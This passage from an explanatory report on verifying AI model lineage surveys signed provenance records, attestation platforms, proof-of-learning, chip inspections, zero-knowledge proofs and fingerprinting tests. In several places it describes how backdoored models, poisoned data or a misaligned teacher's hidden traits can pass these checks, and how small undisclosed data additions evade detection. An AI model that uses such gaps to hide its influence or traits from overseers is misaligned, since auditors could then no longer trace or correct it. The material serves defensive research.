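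B's record could identify M's files by M's root hash, which is short but does not show who vouched for the files. The hash also covers every file in M's manifest, which often includes the same weights in several formats. If the company kept only the files it used, it could not recompute the hash from them. The hash would also change if M's publisher corrected the tokenizer file and signed again, even though the weights had not changed.

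Alternatively, B's record could include M's whole signature, with its certificate and proof of inclusion. An investigator could then check who signed M, and when, even after the publisher had withdrawn M. But one set of files can have several signatures, because the publisher can sign again and a site that distributes the model can add its own. Two models fine-tuned from identical weights might then cite different signatures and appear unrelated. B's record could avoid both problems by including the weights' hashes to identify the parent and the signature as evidence of who vouched for it. This would help only if developers agreed on a common format that other companies' software could read.

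No form of reference proves that the company started from M. M's hash and signature are public, so a company could cite them and train from something else. M's publisher also signed before B existed, so nothing in M's record identifies B, and anyone who finds a flaw in M must search other models' records for M's hash. If the publisher disowns M, B's signature still passes every check. Users need their own rule for that case, and they can apply it only if B's record names M.

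### A training platform as observer

A record is harder to falsify if someone other than the developer writes it. AIBoMGen is a prototype training platform that works this way. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface. The platform runs the training in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and writes an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials. It then signs both with its own key. A verifier can later upload these documents, or any of the files, for the platform to check.

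In tests by Vandendriessche and colleagues on one computer with an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, writing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average. That was 3% of the training time for the shortest jobs, which lasted 13 seconds, and under 0.2% for the longest, which lasted 231 seconds. The recording time stayed nearly constant because the tests varied how long the model trained. Hashing takes longer for larger files, so a model that fills hundreds of gigabytes would need more than half a second, though probably still little time compared with training it.

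AIBoMGen's restrictions are a greater obstacle than its overhead. Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could bypass the observer or falsify the record. They can use only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression on tables and images. The platform could not have trained B, whose training script came from A, unless the operator first vetted the script and added it. That review would be a good time to record who wrote the script, though the current design does not require this.

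AIBoMGen also checks neither the quality of a dataset nor the intent behind it, so a well-formed but poisoned dataset would pass, as Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher model would pass too, and the platform would sign an accurate record of their hash. The platform is a neutral observer only if its operator is independent of the developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

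### Secure hardware as signer

Laminator, a research system, relies on the processor instead of an independent operator. Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the machine's owner and operating system cannot interfere with. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash and the program's result together, using a key the manufacturer certifies. A verifier who knows what that program does can conclude that the result came from it.

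*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) used this to sign the properties of datasets, training runs, finished models and individual answers. The attestation for a training run ties the finished model's hash to the hashes of the training data and the file that describes the model's architecture. A separate attestation ties the same model's hash to its accuracy on a test set, so a verifier can combine the two. Somebody must still vouch for each measuring program, and the prototype's verifier software contains a fixed list of approved ones.

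| What Laminator attested | Added time | Increase over the same work without attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up of a dataset | 0.04 to 1.1 seconds | 0.36 to 2.05% |
| Training run | 0.02 to 1.4 seconds | At most 0.32% |
| Accuracy test | 0.03 to 1.3 seconds | At most 0.35% |
| Single answer | 0.03 to 0.13 seconds | 40 to 3,955% |

The models had between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters, and all the work ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Training a text classifier with two million parameters took 59 hours. The percentages exclude any slowdown from moving a task into the protected area, because Duddu and colleagues compared each task with the same task already running there. The low figures show that signing adds little overhead for a developer who already uses secure hardware, but they don't show whether a large language model could be trained on it. Duddu and colleagues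 planned to extend Laminator to NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor with its own secure mode.

The attestation for a training run has no field for starting weights, because the experiments trained models from scratch. It could be extended with any property that a Python program can compute, so a version for fine-tuning could include M's hash. AICert, another system that Vandendriessche and colleagues describe, already supports fine-tuning, but only inside one predefined software container. It uses a security chip to tie the settings and dataset hashes to the finished weights.

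Laminator can attest that a given model produced a given output from a given input, which could fill the largest gap in B's chain. If A ran on suitable hardware, its operator could attach such an attestation to every example in the dataset. The record would then show A as a data parent, along with its prompts. At 30 milliseconds each, 90,000 examples would take 45 minutes. Duddu and colleagues also suggest attesting a batch at once, or using the hardware to certify an ordinary signing key that then signs each answer. They report an overhead of 0.17 to 1.17% for the signing key, but their timings work out at 17 to 117%. Much of the remaining overhead comes from rehashing the input files, including the model, for every answer. A server could instead hash the model once when it starts.

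### Testing the KTH criticisms

Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argue that attestation only moves trust to the signer. In their example, an attacker takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model with a complete chain of valid signatures. Training the model again on a clean cluster would not expose the attack, because the hashes would differ even without an attack. They point to a similar case in ordinary software from early 2026, when attackers compromised the build system of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and used it to publish a release that stole passwords and keys.

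AIBoMGen and Laminator are both examples of this. Users of AIBoMGen have to trust the platform's operator and its key. Users of Laminator have to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever approved the measuring program, and researchers have extracted signing keys from Intel's secure hardware. Moving trust can still be worthwhile, because the company that made B might gain from hiding A's role, while the processor's manufacturer probably has no stake in it.

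Cesarano and Monperrus also propose a way for users to take less on trust. Some steps, such as cleaning a dataset or quantising a finished model, give the same output every time. Anyone with the inputs can repeat these steps and compare hashes, so only the training itself has to rely on attestation. This works for the quantised copy of B but less well for B's dataset, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and A would write a different dataset if asked again. When models write the training data and code, attestation has to cover those steps as well as the training run. Cesarano and Monperrus also mention hardware attestation and checking whether a repeated run gives statistically similar results, but say that neither yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

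Their other main criticism overstates the limits on what SLSA and in-toto can record. They argue that the formats can represent only steps with a single parent and a repeatable result, which makes them unsuitable for merging or distillation. But AIBoMGen lists the datasets and the base model in one in-toto record as inputs to a training run that nobody could repeat exactly. Tan and colleagues' gate would add a record of decisions, which Cesarano and Monperrus rightly want in the lineage graph.

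The criticism is stronger about how the records fit together. AIBoMGen covers only the training step, and Vandendriessche and colleagues leave it to future work to link models' bills of materials automatically. A list of input files also doesn't show whether each parent model contributed weights, training data or something else. Cesarano and Monperrus call for a shared convention on what each organisation attests, in how much detail and to whom, but none of these proposals provides one. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that the quality of records will vary widely between organisations, and that software will have to fall back on partial checks when a supplier's records are sparse.

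The lack of a convention would directly affect B's testers. They need to know whether A and M share a base model, and they could not learn this from even a flawless record of the company's own work, because the information is in the records of the makers of A and M.

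## Can an outsider check that a training run happened as recorded?

An outsider can check a training record by repeating parts of the training or by verifying a mathematical proof that it took place. So far, researchers have demonstrated both methods only on models far smaller than the largest ones. Even a successful check doesn't show who wrote the training code or why the data was chosen.

In the worked example, the company's signed record doesn't prove that it trained B from M, and even a faithful rerun of the whole job wouldn't reproduce B's hash. So a check has to accept a near match or avoid rerunning the job altogether.

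### Rerunning segments of the training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how far two training runs drift apart. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order. The repeat ended 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model would. When they repeated single steps, the difference was only about 0.1% of that distance.

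Their method, *proof-of-learning*, therefore repeats short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint, so that differences have little time to build up. They designed it to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check training work that a company has outsourced. It works as follows:

1. The company records the starting weights and settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.
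2. At every step, it logs which training examples it used and a hash of them. Every *k* steps, it also saves a checkpoint.
3. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
4. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the company claims they were random, a statistical test can check that. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own.
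5. The verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment and picks the largest moves, where a falsified segment is easiest to spot.
6. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, checks the hashes of the logged examples, repeats the *k* steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log.

A segment that starts at step *t* passes if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

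where W is the checkpoint in the log, W′ is the verifier's result, d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance must be larger than the error of any honest rerun and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models.

For example, suppose the fine-tuning of B took 10,000 steps and the company saved a checkpoint every 100, which gives 100 segments. On a scale where independently trained models are 1 apart, honest reruns land within 0.02 of the logged checkpoint, so the verifier sets δ to 0.03. A rerun of segment 41 lands 0.015 away and passes, but a rerun of segment 73 lands 0.2 away and fails, so the logged data and settings do not lead from the checkpoint at the start of that segment to the one at its end.

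The verifier can save work by checking only a sample. Rerunning 20 of the 100 segments costs about a fifth as much as the original training. If 10 segments are false and the verifier chooses at random, the probability of missing all 10 is

C(90, 20) / C(100, 20) ≈ 0.095

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The verifier would therefore catch the company about 90% of the time. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 20%, which is one reason to pick suspicious segments instead of relying on chance.

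The first segment is especially useful for B because the verifier can load M's published files, repeat the first 100 steps and see whether the result is close to the company's first checkpoint. Together with checks on the later segments, this gives evidence that B descends from M, which no signature can provide. Tracing the lineage further back requires a log from M's publisher, and then from the makers of any model that M started from. Small error rates add up along a chain of logs. If each honest proof passes 99% of the time, five in a row all pass about 95% of the time.

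A company can keep its dataset private at first by publishing only the hashes, then show the verifier the examples in the chosen segments. The more often training reuses the data, the more the company reveals. If the verifier reruns a fraction r of each pass through the dataset, the expected share revealed after E passes is 1 − (1 − r)ᴱ. If r is one tenth, a single pass reveals a tenth of the data, and the 200 passes in the ResNet experiment reveal practically all of it.

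### Setting the tolerance

Researchers have built false proofs that early schemes of this kind would accept. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) later compared the errors in such forgeries with those in honest reruns, using models trained on tables, images and text. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier can therefore detect them by keeping the tolerance close to the honest error, as in the example above. A tolerance near the upper limit that Jia and colleagues allow would be far too loose.

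To set a tight tolerance, verifiers need good measurements of how much error an honest run produces, and that error depends on hardware and software. Some researchers argue that verifiers should accept no error at all. Suliman and colleagues agree that this is possible when the verifier has the original hardware and software, but consider it unrealistic otherwise. They also conjecture that finding a forgery with no error may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models. Their reassessment covers only the forgeries known at the time.

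Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of what matters to users. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that models with similar weights can behave differently, so a checkpoint within the tolerance may still behave differently in some way from the one the verifier's rerun produced.

### Checking which data the company used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal than proof-of-learning, which has to stop only cheats who want to use less computing power than real training would take. A company that has trained on forbidden data might willingly use more than that to hide it. The paper's goal, *proof-of-training-data*, is a procedure that almost always accepts an honest account of the data and almost always rejects a false one, however the company produced it, provided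 the computation was feasible. The paper offers tests towards this goal but does not claim that they are provably secure.

The company has to show the verifier a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the training code, the settings and random seeds, and the checkpoints. These are often among a company's most closely guarded secrets, so the method assumes that the company trusts the verifier to protect them.

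One of the tests concerns the order of the training data. The company must compute its random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order. Changing a single character in the dataset changes the order completely, so the company can't easily substitute a more acceptable dataset later and claim that it produced the same checkpoints. In B's case, M supplies the starting weights, so the seed would determine only the order.

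Another test uses the tendency of models to memorise what they have just seen. A model's *loss* on an example measures how badly it predicts that example. For an example x and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation = (average loss on examples held back from training) − (loss on x)

This value jumps just after the model trains on x and then gradually fades. The verifier samples examples from each segment and checks that the jump appears at the right checkpoint. If it doesn't, the company may not have used the data it listed. The test requires running the model but not training it, so it takes little enough compute to apply to every segment.

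Choi and colleagues report that verification can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. That figure covers the two new tests, using a 1% sample of the data, but not rerunning any segments. Their main experiments divided training into 18 segments, so rerunning one would add another 5.6%.

Those reruns are hard to avoid, because the memorisation test can't find data that the company left out of the transcript. The verifier doesn't know which examples to try. In one experiment, the researchers added undisclosed computer code, equal to 5% of the data, to a single segment. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but rerunning the segment exposed the code. Choi and colleagues report that their methods address all the forgeries published against proof-of-learning by then. They support this with experiments for some forgeries and with arguments for the others. They acknowledge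 that small additions of data can still escape detection, even when they are large enough to plant a backdoor. An undisclosed data parent might therefore go unnoticed if it supplied only a little of the data.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts, because the company can't fix the data in advance. Kim and Choi found that a judge model's preferences could affect a student model in this kind of training.

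The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of text. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, such a run takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³, or about 48,000 times as many. The memorisation signal was clearer in a model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging, but the signal seemed to weaken near the end of training.

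According to Cesarano and Monperrus, this gap remained in 2026. Allen and colleagues discuss schemes that accept a result unless somebody reruns the work and disputes it. They say training is much harder to check this way than the use of a finished model, and they leave open which of these schemes would suit training.

### Finding training runs that nobody reported

A transcript covers only a run that the company discloses. The company could have trained dozens of versions of B and submitted the transcript of only one, since proof-of-training-data is designed to allow repeated experiments with different seeds. If A chose which version to keep, the transcript would not show the versions A rejected.

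Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to find unreported runs by monitoring computer chips. The title refers to a large language model from DeepMind. The proposal has three parts:

- **On the chip:** Built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores its hash where an inspector can find it.
- **In the data centre:** The company keeps a training transcript for each run. When inspectors find a hash, the company must provide a transcript that leads to those weights.
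- **In the supply chain:** Governments keep a register of who owns each specialised AI chip, so that a company cannot hide some of them from inspectors.

Inspectors could then check whether the transcript complies with rules on total computing power, types of data, the share of reinforcement learning or scores on tests of dangerous abilities. To protect trade secrets, the company would at first hand over only hashes of its files. It would later supply the files themselves to an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, which would check the transcript without showing the files to the inspectors.

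Inspectors would need to visit only a sample of chips. Suppose the legal limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and a company with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips trains a model to twice that limit. The illegal half would occupy about 3,800 chips for 30 days. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in that time. A randomly chosen chip would then hold incriminating evidence with probability

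q = 0.038 × 0.95 ≈ 0.036

and n inspections would find some with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. About 63 inspections every 30 days, or roughly 770 a year, give a 90% chance of detection. With a limit at GPT-3's level, the same company would need about 24,300 inspections a year, because a smaller run leaves evidence on fewer chips.

Shavit also estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of about 10²⁵ operations worldwide. The estimate assumes that there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector does a thousand inspections a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

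The inspection arithmetic is the easiest part of the system, which Shavit presents as a high-level design with several open problems, including how to check transcripts securely. Many AI chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and the on-chip software can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The system also doesn't apply to small-scale training, so it could miss the fine-tuning of B even if M came from a run large enough to monitor.

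### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Rerunning the training requires someone, or at least a trusted computer, to handle the company's data and weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the company show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For training, the statement is that a declared procedure turned a particular dataset into a particular set of weights.

The company first publishes a *commitment* to the data and the weights, which fixes their contents without disclosing them, much as a hash does. Software translates the training calculations into a system of equations. The company then produces a proof that it knows values satisfying the equations and matching the commitment. The verifier can usually check the proof in far less time than the company took to produce it. If the cryptography is sound, a false statement has a negligible chance of passing,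 so the verifier doesn't have to choose a sample of segments or a distance tolerance.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. A proof of training has to cover every training step, and each step consists of a prediction, a calculation of how every trainable weight affected the error, and an update to those weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with four earlier ones: a method by Garg and colleagues, Confidential-DPproof, ZKAudit and Kaizen.

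| System | Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, a simple classifier | 1,000 | Training | 10 minutes, after about an hour to make the commitment |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | Training with a privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | One training step | 328 seconds |
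| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One test of a finished model | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model | 13 billion | One test of a finished model | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take 102 days. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 17,000 times as many as Kaizen's model. Allen and colleagues describe proofs of training as prototypes and substantially harder than proofs about a finished model's outputs.

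zkLLMPoT lets a company prove how well a finished checkpoint predicts text chosen by an auditor. It does not prove that any training took place, although its name refers to proof of training. The company commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the text, so it can't adapt the checkpoint to the test. Liang and colleagues caution against reading a certificate from their system as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

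Such a certificate could still help with the approval of B. A tested the checkpoints, and the person who approved B had to rely on A's report. Proofs of the scores would let that person confirm them without trusting A. But each time listed in the table covers a single passage of 512 tokens, and a full evaluation would need many passages. The times are also sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data. The proof applies to a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to integers.

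Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about training itself in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. They reduce the work by training only an adapter. They report that each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, with passages of 2,048 tokens, and that the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds to verify. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 47 to 87 hours, which many companies could manage. The proof requires simplified arithmetic, which by their account raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

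If these figures hold for large base models, zero-knowledge proofs could already cover some fine-tuning runs like B's. However, the researchers made the measurements themselves, and Allen and colleagues judged a year later that such proofs were at the prototype stage, which is hard to reconcile with the figures. Independent tests on a named base model would be more convincing, but the result would still apply only to training an adapter, not to training a large model from scratch, where every weight changes.

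### What a successful check leaves open

If a verifier checks every segment of B's training and all of them pass, the verifier has good evidence that M, the dataset and the script together produced the checkpoint. This rules out some serious lies, such as naming the wrong base model, but provides very little information about A.

The transcript contains the training code but has no field for who wrote it. The same script gives the same results whether A or a person wrote it, so rerunning it can't show which of them did. The company could add an author field, but the verifier would have to trust what the company entered, just as with a signed record.

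Similarly, a memorisation test can show that B trained on the dataset but not that A wrote it. The system from Akgül and colleagues attaches a source label to every example and can prove that training stayed within a limit for each category of data. A company could use it to prove that at most a tenth of the examples carried A's label, but not that the labels were correct. Attestation by secure hardware when A generated the data could provide some of the missing evidence.

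These methods also don't show why the company chose the data. Number sequences generated by a misaligned teacher model would pass every check here, as they would on AIBoMGen, whether the company chose them innocently or because it wanted the teacher's hidden trait.

A verifier can only partly check A's choice of checkpoint. The transcript includes the run's saved checkpoints, so the verifier could test the rejected ones and see whether the chosen one was better by the stated measure. But the transcript doesn't record who set that measure, or whether A discarded other datasets before training began.

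A verified transcript gives an investigator the exact script and dataset to search for signs of A. Without one, the investigator may have only the finished weights, and would have to infer from them even that B came from M.

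## Can a model's ancestry be recovered when the records are missing or false?

Tests on a finished model can usually identify its weight parent if nobody has tried to hide it. Fine-tuning changes a model much less than training it from scratch does, so a descendant still resembles its base model in its weights and its answers. Researchers call a feature that persists through fine-tuning a *fingerprint*. The same tests are poor at identifying a teacher whose outputs a model learned from, and they can't identify a code or selection parent at all. In the worked example, an investigator without records could probably establish that B came from M, but not that A was involved.

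### Testing a model through its answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a black-box test of a model's ancestry. The tester only needs to be able to send prompts to the models and read their answers. The test could expose a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own. It could also help a company that discovers a flaw in a base model find the products built on that model.

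The prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, written by five commercial language models. One example is "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The tester avoids sentences with an obvious next word, because almost every model would complete them in the same way. Every model receives the same T prompts, and the tester records only the first token of each answer. The agreement rate between a candidate parent f and a suspect model g is

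μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

where xⱼ is the j-th prompt and 1[…] is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't.

A high agreement rate is weak evidence of ancestry by itself, because unrelated models often agree. In one of the benchmarks, pairs of pre-trained models gave the same token on 33% of prompts on average, and the medium and large versions of GPT-2 did so on 64%. The tester therefore also measures how often g agrees with several *control models*, which have similar abilities to f but are not ancestors of g. To pass the test, f must agree with g more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain.

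For each control, with agreement rate μᵢ, the tester runs a z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions. It gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if f did not really agree with g more often than the control does. Running many such tests gives chance more opportunities to produce a false result, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m controls, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

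αₖ = α / (m − k + 1)

where α is 0.05. The test declares f the parent only if every p-value is at or below its limit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigator sends 1,000 prompts to B, M and three controls. B agrees with M on 56% of them. By the usual formula,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

where p is the average of the two rates being compared.

| Control | Agreement with B (invented) | z | p-value | Limit |
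|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 10.3 | Below 10⁻²⁴ | 0.017 |
| Second | 41% | 6.7 | About 10⁻¹¹ | 0.025 |
| Third | 50% | 2.7 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are below the threshold, so the test identifies M as B's parent. With only 200 prompts and the same rates, the third control's z would fall to 1.2 and its p-value would rise to 0.11. The test would find no match, even though B descends from M.

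If the investigator has no particular parent in mind, a second version of the test takes a set of candidates. It finds which of the candidates and controls agrees with B most often. If that model is a control, the test reports no match. Otherwise, it compares that model with all the other candidates and controls in the same way.

The statistics account only for chance in which prompts the tester drew. A tiny p-value shows that M agrees with B more than the controls do, but this could also happen if the makers of M and B had independently trained on similar data. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the risk of mistaking such similarity for ancestry and can only measure it on models whose ancestry they know.

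### Accuracy of the black-box test

The measurements used two benchmarks, which together had over 600 models from Hugging Face with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. The first had 100 fine-tuned versions of ten well-known models with at least a billion parameters. The second had smaller models, of which 383 descended from one of 57 pre-trained models and 148 had no known parent. All the pre-trained models in each benchmark served as controls.

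*Precision* is the share of the test's matches that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real descendants that it matches to their parent. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90 to 95% and recall 80 to 90%. The results with fewer prompts show a trade-off:

| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
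| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts lowers the test's precision because it also reveals weak resemblances between models that merely learned from similar text. With fewer prompts, the test reveals only strong resemblances, most of which come from shared weights. More prompts also can't raise recall indefinitely, because the true parent had the highest agreement in only 93% of cases among the larger models and 89% among the smaller ones.

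The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used four random controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models included specialists in fields such as medicine and coding, and any two coding models will look alike if all the controls are general-purpose.

Precision was close to 100% when the tester started with one suspected parent. But most of the wrong suspects in that experiment were random models, which are easy to rule out. A company that accuses a rival of copying has probably already noticed a resemblance between their models, so a false match would be harder to rule out.

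The test assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. The benchmarks share this limitation, because Nikolić and colleagues identified the models' true parents from uploaders' declarations, model names and descriptions, and similar weights. If a developer had carefully hidden a model's origin, they would probably have counted the model as independent.

Querying a commercial model thousands of times can be expensive. The researchers reduced the number of prompts by generating 64 at a time and keeping the one on which the known models disagreed most. With this method, 500 prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones, although the formal statistical guarantee no longer applied.

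### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

An investigator who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. In April 2026, the networking company Cisco released free software for this, called the Model Provenance Kit. It can compare two models, or check one model against the fingerprints of about 150 base models to find its relatives. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes the kit as working in two stages.

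The first stage reads the models' configuration files and classes two models as related if their architectures are identical. If the files don't settle the matter, the second stage loads the weights and computes five signals:

- **Embedding anchor similarity** compares the geometry of the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model.
- **Embedding norm distribution** compares the sizes of the embeddings, which reflect how often words appeared in the training data.
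- **Norm layer fingerprint** compares the small layers that rescale numbers as they pass through the model, which fine-tuning barely changes.
- **Layer energy profile** compares how the magnitude of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.
- **Weight-value cosine** compares the weights themselves in a sample of matching layers. For independently trained models, the correlation is close to zero.

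The kit combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1 and counts 0.70 or more as a match. It skips any signal it can't compute, for example because the models have different numbers of layers. It reports tokenizer similarity but leaves it out of the score, since unrelated models such as StableLM and Pythia can share a tokenizer.

The first stage is hard to justify as a test of ancestry because, as Help Net Security itself points out, a configuration file doesn't show whether anyone copied the weights. Two Pythia models trained from different starting weights, like those that Tang, Anand and Paulo compared, could have identical configuration files. The first stage would then class them as related, misleading a tester who wants to know whether A and M share starting weights. The tester should check the weight signals even after a first-stage match.

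Cisco evaluated its own tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and reports 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall. The tool matched every model that had only been fine-tuned or quantised. It also distinguished Llama 2 from open_llama, an independent reproduction of Llama's design.

It misclassified four pairs. In one, developers had distilled a 12-layer model into a four-layer model half as wide. In another, the developers had rebuilt the vocabulary before training the model further on a specialised subject. Cisco regards these as fundamental limits of comparing two models' weights. Help Net Security attributes all four errors to extreme changes like these, but the published percentages imply three missed relatives and one false match between unrelated models. One false match among 56 unrelated pairs is too little evidence for a reliable error rate.

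The kit can also read files on the tester's own computer, so the weights need not be public, but the tester must have a copy. The French technology site Clubic suggests the kit would now detect undisclosed base models like the one behind Cursor's Composer 2, but outsiders can't use it for that if the company keeps the weights on its own servers.

### Newer fingerprints

Four newer methods differ mainly in how much access they need. LLMPrint, from Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, suits a company that has its own model's weights but can reach the suspect model only over the internet. The company searches for prompts on which its model only just prefers one word to another. Many models might share a strong preference, but a very slight one is almost arbitrary. An unrelated model matches it mainly by luck, while a descendant usually keeps it. About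 300 such prompts make a fingerprint, and the tester counts how many of the preferences the suspect shares. The threshold for a match is

τ = mean + z × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from models known to be unrelated, and the tester chooses z.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on 693 fine-tuned or quantised versions of five base models. Using only a suspect model's text output, it detected 81 to 98% of a base model's descendants, depending on the base model and the type of change, and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of non-descendants. The fine-tuned descendants it missed had often lost much of their general ability. For example, the missed descendants of Mistral-7B scored about 20% lower than their base on standard benchmarks. Building a fingerprint for an eight-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. Hu and colleagues argue that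 random prompts, as used in the Nikolić test, are less reliable after developers modify a model, but they did not include that test in their experiments.

SELF requires the weights of both models. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, take two matrices from each of the first eight attention layers, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. They multiply these query and key matrices together in two ways and keep the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the other. These numbers summarise how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. A small change to a matrix can't move its singular values far:

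|σᵢ(X + Δ) − σᵢ(X)| ≤ ‖Δ‖

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value, X is the original matrix, Δ is the change that fine-tuning made, and ‖Δ‖ is the most that Δ can stretch any vector of length 1. After rescaling the values, SELF adds up the absolute differences between the two models and reports a match if the total is below 24.

CodeLlama, made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, scored 12.7 against Llama 2, while the nearest unrelated model scored 34.5. On a benchmark of 65 models from seven families, SELF was right 99.6% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold partly by its accuracy on the same benchmark, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99% accuracy. The main failure was a merged model that contained only a small proportion of its ancestor's weights.

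The remaining two methods use a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) average a model's activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. They use the direction of the difference as the fingerprint and call it a refusal vector, because safety training shapes how a model responds to harmful requests. For all 76 derivatives they tested, the closest match among six known families was the correct one. Their proposed cut-off for rejecting models from outside those families would have rejected all eight independently trained models they compared.

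*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents TrFP, a method that measures how much each layer of a model changes the activations for 200 private test sentences. TrFP correctly classified all the pairs of models tested, 98 related and 672 unrelated.

| Test | Access to the known model | Access to the suspect | Tested on | Relatives detected | False matches |
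|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | Answers | Over 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |
| Cisco's kit | Weights | Weights | 111 pairs | 94.6% | 1 of 56 unrelated pairs (implied) |
| LLMPrint | Weights | Answers | 693 variants of five models | 81–98% | 0–1.5% of unrelated models |
| SELF | Weights | Weights | 65 models from seven families | 97.9% | 1% of unrelated pairs (threshold set to allow this) |
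| Refusal vectors | Activations | Activations | 76 derivatives of six models | 100% assigned to the right family | None of eight unrelated models |
| TrFP | Activations | Activations | 770 pairs from seven families | 100% | None of 672 unrelated pairs |

The figures in the last two columns are not directly comparable. For example, REEF, an older method that also compares activations, scored 100% in Xu and Sheng's comparison because the task was to choose the closest of six families. When Tang, Wu and colleagues used it to decide whether two models were related at all, it accepted all 672 unrelated pairs as related. They offer two explanations. First, the standard formula for comparing activations is heavily biased when there are few test sentences and many activations. It gave a similarity of 0.976 between two sets of random numbers. Second, even after they corrected the bias, unrelated models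 had similar activations, probably because the models had been trained on similar data.

Even this result is not settled. Zhang and colleagues tested REEF with the same question set and layer on a partly different group of models. Unrelated models had similarities of only 0.19 to 0.24, well below the 0.5 that counts as a match, but with another dataset they rose to 0.59 to 0.68. An accuser could therefore choose a dataset that makes an unrelated model look like a copy. Testers can prevent this by agreeing on the inputs in advance or by using a method, such as SELF, that needs no inputs.

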